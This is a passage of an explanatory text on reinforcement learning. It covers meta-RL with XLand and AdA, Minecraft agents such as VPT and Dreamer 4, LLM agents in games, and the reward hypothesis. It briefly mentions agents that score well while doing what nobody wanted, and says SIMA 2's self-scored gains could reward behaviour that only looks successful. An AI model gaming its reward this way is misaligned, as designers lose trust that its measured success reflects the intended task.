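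The other obstacle is the delay before the reward. With γ = 0.997, a reward 24,000 steps away is discounted to about 5 × 10⁻³² of its value. Faster block breaking shortens the route, but even a reward 6,000 steps away keeps only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of its value. To keep half its value over 24,000 steps, γ would have to be about 0.99997. OpenAI Five eventually trained with a horizon of 14 minutes, so long horizons are possible, but that agent received frequent rewards along the way and used far more computation.

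The OpenAI experiment gives some idea of what happens without rewards for intermediate items. Its agent learned only 17 of 107 items when it was rewarded solely for the one requested. That task was still easier than one that rewards only diamonds, because some of the requests were for simple items such as dirt or planks.

A bonus for any new item would be a compromise between the two rewards. It would still encourage the agent to make tools, but it would equally reward making ladders, doors and hoes, which don't lead to diamonds. Training Dreamer with this bonus, plus a reward for the diamond, would help show how much of its success depended on having the right 12 items on the list.

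## Can a trained agent solve a new task within minutes?

Dreamer needed about nine days of training to learn to obtain its 12 Minecraft items, and it would have to train again for a task with different rules. Meta-reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this retraining by first training an agent on a very large number of different tasks, so that it can then learn an unfamiliar one from a few attempts.

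### Learning with fixed weights

Two groups published the method in November 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both used a recurrent network, which carries a memory (a list of numbers) from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. The agent makes several attempts, or trials, at the same task and keeps its memory from one trial to the next. The program clears the memory only when the task changes. (Duan and colleagues use "trial" for the whole series of attempts.)

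Training slowly adjusts the network's weights, over many tasks, to increase the total reward from each series of trials. The weights then stay fixed, so if the agent does better on its third trial than on its first, the improvement has to come from its memory. The weights contain a way of learning, and the memory holds what the agent has found out about the current task. By contrast, DiscoRL, the learned update rule tested on Atari, still changes an agent's weights while the agent learns a game.

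Because the total covers the whole series, an agent can end up with more reward by giving up some early to gain information. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, this incentive to explore is implicit, so nobody has to add a bonus for novelty.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a bandit problem, a choice among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Nine of the 11 arms paid 1 and one paid 5. The last arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payout identified the arm that paid 5. For example, 0.2 meant arm 2. The agent had five pulls. Trying the ordinary arms one by one until one pays 5, then staying with it, earns 11 on average. Pulling the informative arm first earns 20.55 on average, 0.55 from that pull and 5 from each of the other four. The trained agent used the second strategy. In the group's bandit tests, an agent that didn't receive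 the reward as an input did no better than chance.

With unrelated arms, Duan and colleagues' agent performed nearly as well as human-designed bandit methods. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 439 on average, compared with 464 for the best method and 250 for random choices. The same type of network matched the best method when they trained it to imitate that method, so it could represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

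In another experiment, an agent trained on 1,000 small mazes and was then tested on 1,000 others. When it reached the target, it took an average of 52 steps on its first attempt at a maze and 39 on its second. It had only two attempts per maze during training, and it didn't improve further when given three more. It also sometimes forgot where the target was.

Wang and colleagues adapted a 1949 experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. Their agent chose between two new pictures, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. The first choice had to be a guess, but successful agents chose correctly from the second trial on. Of the training runs that used the more reliable of two network designs, 43% produced a successful agent.

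What an agent learns this way depends on its training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on two-armed bandits in which one arm was always bad if the other was good. On bandits with unrelated arms, these agents did worse than agents trained on that kind of bandit. An agent meant to adapt to many kinds of task therefore needs a wide variety of training tasks.

### What makes up an XLand task

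DeepMind's XLand (2021) provides this variety by generating 3D worlds and games to play in them. DeepMind trained the first XLand agents to do well on a new task at the first attempt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with rules that an agent may have to discover. Its agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), was trained to discover them over several trials.

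A single-player task in XLand 2.0 has three parts:

- The world consists of terrain, a starting position for the player, and objects such as cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple or yellow.
- The goal is a condition that is either true or false, such as "the player holds a black pyramid" or "the yellow sphere is not near the purple cube". "Near" means within one metre.
- Production rules change the objects. When a rule's condition becomes true, the objects it names disappear and others may appear.

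The agent receives a reward only while the goal condition is true. Each trial lasts a fixed time, between 10 and 40 seconds, so an agent that solves the task sooner earns more reward. The agent sees the world from its own viewpoint and acts 7.5 times a second.

In each task, a production rule can be visible to the agent, partly hidden or fully hidden. To create a task, the generator makes a chain of rules that leads to the goal, then adds as many as ten distracting objects. It also adds dead-end rules, which can use up an object the agent needs and make the task unsolvable until the next trial. Even with limits on the number of objects and rules, more than 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible.

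People wrote the language for these goals. It has only four relations (touching, near, holding and seeing) and their negations, so "tidy the room" can't be an XLand goal. The agent receives its goal as six numbers, which give the relation, whether to negate it, and the shape and colour of each object. Unlike a DQN agent, which has to find out from the score what a game rewards, AdA receives a description of what it will be rewarded for, though it may have to find out how the world works.

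### Three trials, worked by hand

Suppose the goal is to hold a black pyramid. The world contains a yellow sphere, a purple cube and a black cube, but no pyramid. There are two hidden rules:

- If the yellow sphere is near the purple cube, both disappear and a black pyramid appears.
- If the yellow sphere is near the black cube, both disappear and a purple sphere appears.

Each trial lasts 20 seconds, or 150 decisions, and we count a reward of 1 for every decision made while the agent is holding the pyramid. The three trials might go like this:

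| Trial | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent carries the yellow sphere to the black cube and gets a purple sphere. It can no longer make a pyramid. | 0 |
| 2 | It carries the yellow sphere to the purple cube, and picks up the black pyramid after 16 seconds. | 30 |
| 3 | It goes straight to the right objects and picks up the pyramid after 6 seconds. | 105 |

The world resets to its starting state before each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Without that memory, it would be as likely to make the same mistake in trial 3 as in trial 1.

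Bauer and colleagues score an agent on its last trial only. They divide its reward by the best reward from a copy of AdA that received extra training on the test tasks. If that copy earned 120 here, the agent's score would be 105/120, or 0.875.

### Training AdA

AdA learns with Muesli, an algorithm related to MuZero. Its model predicts rewards, values and action probabilities up to four steps ahead. To improve the policy, Muesli calculates target probabilities by multiplying each action's probability by e^A, where A is the action's advantage after scaling and clipping, and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose two actions each have a probability of 0.5, and their scaled advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. The targets are about 0.73 and 0.27, and training moves the network's probabilities towards them.

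AdA uses a Transformer-XL as its memory, which can access stored results from earlier steps instead of compressing everything into one running summary. The memory effectively covers 1,800 steps, or four minutes, which is enough for six trials of the maximum length. Bauer and colleagues found that an ordinary recurrent network of the same total size couldn't adapt to these tasks. Giving that network access to some of its earlier states closed most of the performance gap.

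Large networks were hard to train from scratch, so the researchers used distillation, in which one network learns to match another's outputs. They first trained a smaller teacher by reinforcement learning alone. For the first four billion steps of AdA's training, AdA chose the actions, and an extra loss moved its action probabilities towards those the teacher gave in the same situations. In one test without a teacher, a network with 265 million Transformer parameters did worse than one with 23 million. With the smaller network as its teacher, it did clearly better.

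Distillation also helped when the teacher and student were the same size and the student's total experience included the teacher's. Bauer and colleagues suspect that networks form poor internal representations early in training, and that a new student can avoid them.

The single-player version of AdA has 353 million parameters in total. It trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play at 7.5 decisions a second. Training took five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, including one week for the teacher. AdA can learn a new task in minutes only because of this training.

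### Choosing which tasks to practise

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn much from them. OpenAI's Minecraft curriculum tracked the agent's success rate on each of 107 items, but AdA's training pool contained 25 billion tasks, far too many to track this way. Bauer and colleagues tried two methods for judging a task from only a few runs.

In no-op filtering, the agent plays each new task ten times, and so does a policy that does nothing. The task is accepted only if the agent scores well in no more than half of its runs, its results differ from the do-nothing policy's, and its results vary from one run to another.

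Prioritised level replay looks for tasks with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. The best possible reward is unknown for a random task, so the program uses the agent's prediction errors as a substitute:

|r + γV(s′) − V(s)|

This is the size of the temporal-difference error from the corridor example. If the agent's estimate for a situation is 10, and the next step brings no reward and an estimate of 6, the error is 4.06 with γ = 0.99. The program averages these errors over the last trial only, because large errors in earlier trials may just mean that the agent is still exploring. Large errors in the last trial suggest that it hasn't mastered the task. The substitute is imperfect because errors also tend to grow as the agent earns more reward.

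The program keeps the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimates. One time in five, it draws a task from this archive for the agent to train on. Otherwise it evaluates a new random task, which replaces the lowest-ranked one if its estimate is higher.

Both methods produced far better agents than random selection did, and prioritised level replay worked better, especially when the agent had many trials. The selected tasks became more complex during training, although neither method was designed to increase complexity. People still had to write the task generator and the selection rules.

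### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with combinations of goals and rules it hadn't seen in training. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came from going from one trial to two. AdA was still improving at 13 trials, although it had trained with at most six. With only one trial, it scored as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt hadn't made its first attempts worse.

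In one hand-made task, the player has to combine the right pair of objects and avoid a combination that destroys them. AdA tried different pairs in the early trials. Once it found the right pair, it fetched the objects more and more efficiently. After eight trials, it scored close to the copy of AdA that had received extra training on such tasks.

A separate version of the agent, trained on both single-player tasks and two-player tasks with a shared goal, improved on almost 90% of new two-player tasks. Two copies playing together learned to divide the work, for instance by passing objects over a wall. They received a reward for reaching the shared goal and no extra reward for cooperating.

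Unlike the bandit agent, AdA apparently didn't give up early reward to gain information. It receives the number of trials remaining as an input, but it scored the same on the first of eight trials as it did when it had only one. This may be the best policy in XLand, or it may result from the discount factor, which makes rewards in later trials count for less.

### AdA and 100 human players

To compare AdA with people, the researchers recruited 100 players for 30 hand-made tasks. The players first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and the mechanics of XLand. Because players would remember a task they had already attempted, each player did each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials.

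Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs. Eight trials take at most five minutes and 20 seconds, so "human timescale" fairly describes this result.

Comparing their skill is harder. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so Bauer and colleagues also gave each group's scores divided by that group's own maximum. This corrects for a constant handicap such as lag, but it also removes any real difference in skill, so it shows only how quickly each group improved. Their preparation also differed, since AdA had trained in XLand for the equivalent of centuries, while the players had only 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of experience with physical objects.

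People and AdA had very different results on some tasks. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. People could solve this by pushing them with a third object, but AdA couldn't, probably because XLand's generator rarely produces tasks that need such a tool. In Small Workstation, the player has to combine objects on a high plateau without knocking them off the edge. AdA solved a version of this task that people failed.

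A demonstration sometimes helped. In one task, AdA had to turn right to reach a yellow cube, but it kept going left, towards a black one. It had apparently acquired a preference for black cubes or for turning left, so it may have learned a wrong goal. When an expert controlled AdA's character during the first trial, AdA went to the yellow cube in the second. Demonstrations didn't help with Spacer Tool, even when a person showed the complete solution. Bauer and colleagues' project website has videos of other tasks on which AdA failed or hardly adapted.

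### Larger networks, longer memories and more tasks

In further experiments, Bauer and colleagues varied one part of the system at a time:

| What changed | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer parameters | 6 million to 265 million | Higher scores, especially with more trials |
| Effective memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, especially with more trials |
| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Higher scores with the larger pool, especially for the larger network |

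The larger pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, and the smaller one combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. The larger network benefited more from the extra tasks, perhaps because it overfits more easily to a small pool.

A large number of tasks isn't enough if they are all alike. When every task took place in an empty room, networks with more than 42 million Transformer parameters did worse than smaller ones. With varied terrain, scores kept rising up to 75 million parameters, the largest size in that test. But the two groups of agents had different teachers, so the terrain may not explain the whole difference.

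Larger networks also need more computation to run. When all agents had the same total computation, those with about 57 million Transformer parameters performed best. The researchers suspect that their software ran large networks inefficiently during play. When they counted only the computation for updating the weights, larger networks did better.

How well AdA adapted also depended on how many trials it had in training. Agents that trained with up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. Agents with a longer memory that trained with up to 24 trials kept improving in sessions of more than 30 minutes.

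### Open versions and generated worlds

Researchers outside DeepMind can use XLand-MiniGrid, an open-source program from 2023 that keeps XLand's goals and production rules but replaces the 3D world with a flat grid. Learning with fixed weights is now often called in-context reinforcement learning, and agents can be trained to do it without live play. In 2022, for example, Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on recordings of other agents learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in February 2026, traces the field's development up to AdA.

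Tasks could also come from models that generate whole worlds. Google DeepMind's Genie models turn a text description into a moving scene that responds to the user's actions. Unlike Dreamer's world model, which imitates an existing game, Genie can produce new environments.

The company has long proposed training agents in these worlds. When it introduced Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that the model could let future agents train in "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds". The keynote abstract for its successor, NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, describes a similar aim. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, DeepMind says that Genie 3 lets agents train in more open-ended worlds without anyone programming all the physical rules in advance. SIMA 2, an agent built on the language model Gemini, has since improved by practising in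 Genie 3 worlds.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the latest version of Genie on 27 October. The new version adds sound and more realistic physics, and users can change the world with text instructions as they explore it. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, still lists worlds where agents learn new skills under "future applications". It also describes an early robotics experiment in which a Gemini model writes a plan and Genie 4 simulates the steps, but this example doesn't show a robot learning from the simulation.

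Genie 4 would be difficult to use for training like AdA's. It supports about a minute of continuous interaction, which is enough for one XLand trial but not for six long ones. Its objects and visual details can also change over time, whereas AdA could learn from its mistakes only because the hidden rules stayed the same in every trial.

A generated world also lacks a reward function. XLand's program can check whether the player is holding a black pyramid because it keeps track of every object. According to The Decoder, Genie 3 generates its worlds directly from text and the user's actions instead of starting from explicit 3D models. A program would therefore probably have no list of objects to check. A person or another model would have to judge from the images whether the agent had succeeded, and any wrong judgments would affect what the agent learned.

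## How does learning from reward alone compare with starting from human knowledge?

AdA trained for the equivalent of 420 years without any recordings of people playing. Other agents first learn from text or video made by people, then from reward. This can greatly reduce the practice they need, but researchers disagree about how much an agent can learn from human data and how much it can learn from reward alone.

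### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed that the abilities we associate with intelligence could all arise from maximising a reward. To score well, a robot rewarded only for how clean a kitchen is would have to recognise dirty dishes, remember where they go and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. In a rich enough environment, a simple reward therefore requires perception, memory and social skills, without anyone setting a separate objective for each. The paper conjectured that powerful agents would learn such abilities in practice, but gave no guarantee about how much experience they would need.

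Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) responded to the success of language models, which learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. They argued that good human data was running out and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They wanted agents to produce their own data by acting over long periods, with rewards based on measurable results, such as a heart rate or an exam mark. Their approach still allows agents to start from human knowledge. One of their examples, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

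Critics have challenged the case for reward on several grounds. Vamplew and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), objected to combining conflicting aims into a single number. Marcus had already argued, in response to AlphaZero, that minds need innate structure. Similarly, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, pointed out in 2025 that a zebra can run soon after birth, which it can't have learned by trial and error. He considers training on internet text a crude substitute for the evolution that gave the zebra this ability. A defender of reward can reply that evolution is itself a kind of trial and error, but repeating it is impractical.

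Another objection is that a reward conveys very little information. The result of a Go game carries at most one bit about some 200 moves, while a network that predicts text gets a correction at every word. In 2016, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake that consists mostly of learning to predict. Some agents in earlier sections avoided this problem. AlphaGo Zero's search gave its network a target for every move, and Dreamer learns most of what it knows by predicting its observations.

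Human data can also help an agent find rewards. A recording of someone chopping down a tree shows the agent how to get a reward that it might never reach through random actions.

### VPT: YouTube videos, then reward

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2022 with Video PreTraining, or VPT. YouTube has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. The team paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged their actions. They used these recordings to train one network to work out each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than choosing an action, because the later frames show the result. That network then labelled the YouTube videos, and a second network, with half a billion weights, learned from them to predict the player's next action from earlier frames alone. This pretraining took nine days on 720 graphics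 cards.

The agent then trained with reinforcement learning, with rewards for collecting the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe. As with AlphaStar, a penalty kept the agent close to the behaviour it had learned by imitation. The resulting agent made a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. An agent that trained on the same rewards from random weights earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably.

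That is strong evidence for pretraining, but only for this version of the game, which lacks the convenient actions and faster block breaking that helped DreamerV3 collect diamonds from scratch.

### Dreamer 4: practice inside recorded play

Dreamer 4 learns without practising in the real game at all. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes training it on 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded for VPT, in three stages:

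1. A world model learns to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks. The rewards come from events logged in the recordings.
3. The policy practises inside the model, starting from recorded situations, and learns to collect more of the predicted reward.

The third stage uses only the sign of each advantage, so an action that turns out 0.01 better than expected counts as much as one that turns out 5 better. This keeps tasks with large returns from dominating the training. A penalty again discourages the policy from straying too far from human play.

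In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent based on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. VPT without its reward training usually got no further than sticks, which it made in 53% of episodes. Dreamer 4 also did better than its own imitation stage, especially on the harder items, so training on reward improved on imitation even without new experience of the game. Dreamer 4 had some help during the tests, since people had written the sequence of tasks that led it towards a diamond.

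The researchers say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, counting all 270,000 hours of YouTube video that OpenAI collected for VPT. OpenAI filtered the video to about 70,000 hours before training, so the ratio of data used in training is closer to 28.

Dreamer 4's world model is far more reliable than the one that lost track of the ball in Pong. A person who tried 16 Minecraft tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model tested. But the memory of Dreamer 4's model covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change.

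Most videos on the internet have no record of the player's actions, so the researchers also tested how many recorded actions the model needs. They trained it on all the video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours. This gave 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit on another.

### SIMA 2: a language model at the keyboard

In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a small version of Gemini, which already contained a great deal of knowledge about the world, to play 3D games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. The model learned mostly from recordings of people following instructions such as "craft a stone axe". The team then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

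General knowledge alone was of little use for playing the games. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model completed 3.2% of the test tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. SIMA 2 came close to human success rates in the games it had trained on. In Minecraft, which the team had left out of the gameplay training, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. The training also lowered SIMA 2's scores compared with the original model, by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on mathematics and 19.5% on science.

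The team then had the agent practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game it hadn't trained on. One Gemini model can propose tasks, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent trains on its own scored attempts. In a test with a fixed set of tasks, its scores rose past 50 on every task and exceeded human players' scores on some.

Gemini's scores could supply the reward that Genie's generated worlds lack. But the reported improvement is measured with the same scoring that trained the agent, so behaviour that only looks successful to Gemini would also count. The scoring also depends partly on people, because the team adjusted Gemini's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences.

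### Reward for checkable answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward comes at the end, when a program checks the answer.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, then trained it with reward and no worked solutions. The model received reward for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

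For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the program compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and, like PPO, limits the size of each change. The group's mean replaces the value function, so the method doesn't need a second network to estimate values.

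If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, just as DQN learned nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining makes such failures much less common. Before the reward stage, the model solved 15.6% of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. If it had the same success rate on every problem, 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer. A network with random weights, choosing each token from about 129,000, would write a particular five-token answer about once in 4 × 10²⁵ attempts.

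Reinforcement learning raised the AIME score to 71%. The model also began to write longer chains of reasoning and recheck its steps, though nobody had rewarded either directly. Its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, so the company trained its main model, DeepSeek-R1, on some readable examples before applying reinforcement learning.

By DeepSeek's figures, training R1-Zero with reward took about 101,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for the model it started from. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence of what reward can add to human knowledge, but it provides no evidence about learning without that knowledge.

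DeepSeek also compared learning from reward with imitation on a smaller model. The model scored 47% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Imitation worked better here because the smaller model could copy a stronger one, which had itself learned from reward.

Researchers disagreed about whether the reward stage teaches anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reward-trained models solved more questions than the original models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given hundreds. This suggests that reward mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce before. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and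 it learned to solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Whether reward teaches new abilities may therefore depend on how long the training lasts and which tasks it uses.

### Four Gemini agents and a dragon

By 2026, language models could play long games without any training on the game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They gave the agents this goal in a paragraph of text, with no reward function, although Singh had co-written *Reward is enough*.

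Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, such as one to mine all the iron nearby, and ran it through Mineflayer, a standard library for Minecraft bots. It then read a text report of the result, without seeing the screen, and wrote the next program. The agents shared notes and talked through the game's chat.

The agents had diamonds within two hours and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then they had written 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. They had also died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per agent. One agent searched for the underground portal that leads to the dragon by throwing two magical eyes, which fly towards the portal, and calculating where their paths would cross. It came within 43 metres of the portal.

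The last stage took almost 14 hours because crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon. After about eight hours, an agent worked out that it could reach them by stacking dirt beside each pillar. The agents saved discoveries like this as notes and reusable code, much as AdA kept what it had learned about a task in its memory.

Mineflayer made the task considerably easier because it reported the positions of blocks hidden behind solid rock and could plan walking routes. The game was also on Easy difficulty, and Gemini started with a lot of knowledge about Minecraft. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge all this and say that playing from the screen remains much harder. They say that, to their knowledge, the run was the first of its kind to use only the standard library and a random world. They also cite two earlier dragon kills by language-model agents, one using 37 ready-made Minecraft tools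 and the other in a fixed world without hostile monsters.

A single success also can't show how often the method works. Tom's Hardware reported in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* that OpenAI's model failed to finish Minecraft in a 141-hour test, although it got further than any other AI system tested.

### NetHack with the source code open

NetHack is a dungeon game from the 1980s in which death is permanent. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus report in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* that hand-written bots in a 2021 competition had a median score more than four times that of neural networks. Early language models did no better. On BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, where 0% is the start of the game and 100% is victory, the best model in the table, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, averaged 1.57%. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to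 reason, so that kind of training wasn't enough by itself to make it good at NetHack.

On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. In January, he had expected a model to need a carefully handmade interface, but Astra wrote all of its own, including code for routine actions and files for its notes. The model could also consult NetHack's source code, as expert players often do, so it didn't have to discover the rules through play.

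Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) say in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that the wins by bots and AI agents were narrow and relied on lucky starting conditions and easy characters. Their software-testing company, Antithesis, has a search system that finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of NetHack worlds. The system wins far more reliably than the bots and agents, but it searches for a path through one particular game, as Go-Explore did with its saved games, whereas a player who dies has to start again in a new world.

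### Games that don't state a goal

Prior knowledge of a particular game helps much less in ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, whereas AdA received its goal as six numbers.

NVIDIA tested AVO, an agent system that runs the language model Claude Opus 5 with a long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. The agent received each screen as a grid of text. It completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in ARC Prize's benchmark and scored 100%. The score depends partly on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize had measured about 30% for Claude Opus 5 without AVO, but NVIDIA warns that the two tests differed in too many ways to show how much AVO contributed.

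Public games are also a weaker test than games that developers can't study in advance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on a set that isn't fully public. That result again depended on the surrounding software. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 98.6% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With its hidden reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

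This is a striking result for rapid learning in unfamiliar games, but people designed every game to have a fixed goal and predictable rules. ARC Prize says the benchmark doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Why the results aren't like for like

The systems differ in almost everything that affects how hard their tasks are:

| System | Human knowledge at the start | Input and actions | Practice on the task | Computation |
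|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, Minecraft | No recordings | Images and item counts; 25 actions | 100 million steps | One graphics card for nine days |
| VPT, Minecraft | About 70,000 hours of video | Images; mouse and keyboard | Reinforcement learning in the game | 720 graphics cards for nine days, before the reward stage |
| Dreamer 4, Minecraft | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Images; mouse and keyboard | Only inside its world model | 256 to 1,024 TPUs |
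| SIMA 2, ASKA | Gemini's pretraining and recordings of other games | Images; mouse and keyboard | Its own scored attempts | Further training of a Gemini model |
| Gemini 4 Argon team, Minecraft | Pretraining, including much about Minecraft | Text reports; JavaScript programs | One run of 27 hours | About $520 to run the model |
| GPT-6 Astra, NetHack | Pretraining and the game's source code | Text terminal; commands and code | Three attempts | Running a trained model |
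| AVO, ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5's pretraining | Text grids; game actions | 6,624 actions in 25 games | Running a trained model |

The $520 is an estimate based on Google's introductory prices and excludes the cost of training Gemini, whereas DreamerV3's nine days include all of its training. The team of Gemini agents got diamonds in two hours, while DreamerV3 trained for the equivalent of 58 days of play. These times are of little use for comparing the two ways of learning, because the Gemini agents could locate ore through rock and already knew what to do with it.

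Experiments that change only the starting point have had mixed results. AlphaGo Zero overtook a network trained on human games, but agents without human data made little progress in StarCraft II and in VPT's version of Minecraft. This is probably because an untrained agent wins some games of Go from the start but rarely earns any reward in the other two.

An agent can still learn a lot from reward alone when it can reach the early rewards and each step of practice takes little compute. Cornelisse's Craftax agent reached 71% of the maximum return from scratch, but it took 20 billion steps. At Minecraft's normal speed of 20 steps a second, that would be about 32 years of play.

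## Can a reward function say what its designers mean?

Training on reward makes an agent better at whatever the reward function measures, whether the agent starts from random weights or from pretraining on human videos. Winning at chess or Go is easy to reward directly, but for most goals a designer has to turn a purpose into a formula. Theorists have worked out which goals a formula can express, and engineers have collected many examples of agents that scored well but did something nobody wanted.

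### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton proposed that everything "we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. This is the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

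- For any two options, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent (completeness).
- If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity).
- A preference for A over B stays the same when a coin flip replaces both with the same third option half the time, and likewise for any other odds (independence).
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
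- Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a number γ(t), which depends only on that step (temporal γ-indifference).

The first four come from the standard economic theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that every history h has a utility u(h). The fifth adds that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the equation for the return, except that the discount can differ from step to step. Without the fifth condition, a suitable reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history.

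Some sensible goals fail these conditions. Suppose a delivery robot should earn as much as possible while causing at most one scratch per trip on average. Route A earns 5 and causes no scratches, while route B earns 10 and causes 1.5, so the robot should take route A. Now suppose a coin flip cancels half of all trips. Route B then averages 0.75 scratches per planned trip, which is within the limit, so the robot should take route B. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function can express the goal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example of a goal with a limit on an average.

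The assumption that preferences are complete is also open to question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode only goals whose parts we can compare and measure on a common scale. Someone who thinks justice and mercy sometimes can't be ranked has no complete set of preferences to encode.

### Two rooms with two buttons

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that a reward function cannot express if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

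A smaller example, based on one of theirs, has two rooms with two buttons each. Pressing either button takes the agent to the other room. The task is to press button 1 in one room and button 2 in the other, but either room can be the one where the agent presses button 1. If we write a policy as the button pressed in each room, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are acceptable, while (1, 1) and (2, 2) are not.

A reward function for this task would have to give both acceptable policies the highest possible return, M, and the other two less. But each button adds a fixed amount to the return, whatever the agent presses in the other room. The two acceptable policies together press every button once, as do the two unacceptable ones, so each pair's returns add up to 2M. Since neither unacceptable policy can have a return above M, both must have a return of exactly M. Any reward function that makes the acceptable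 policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal.

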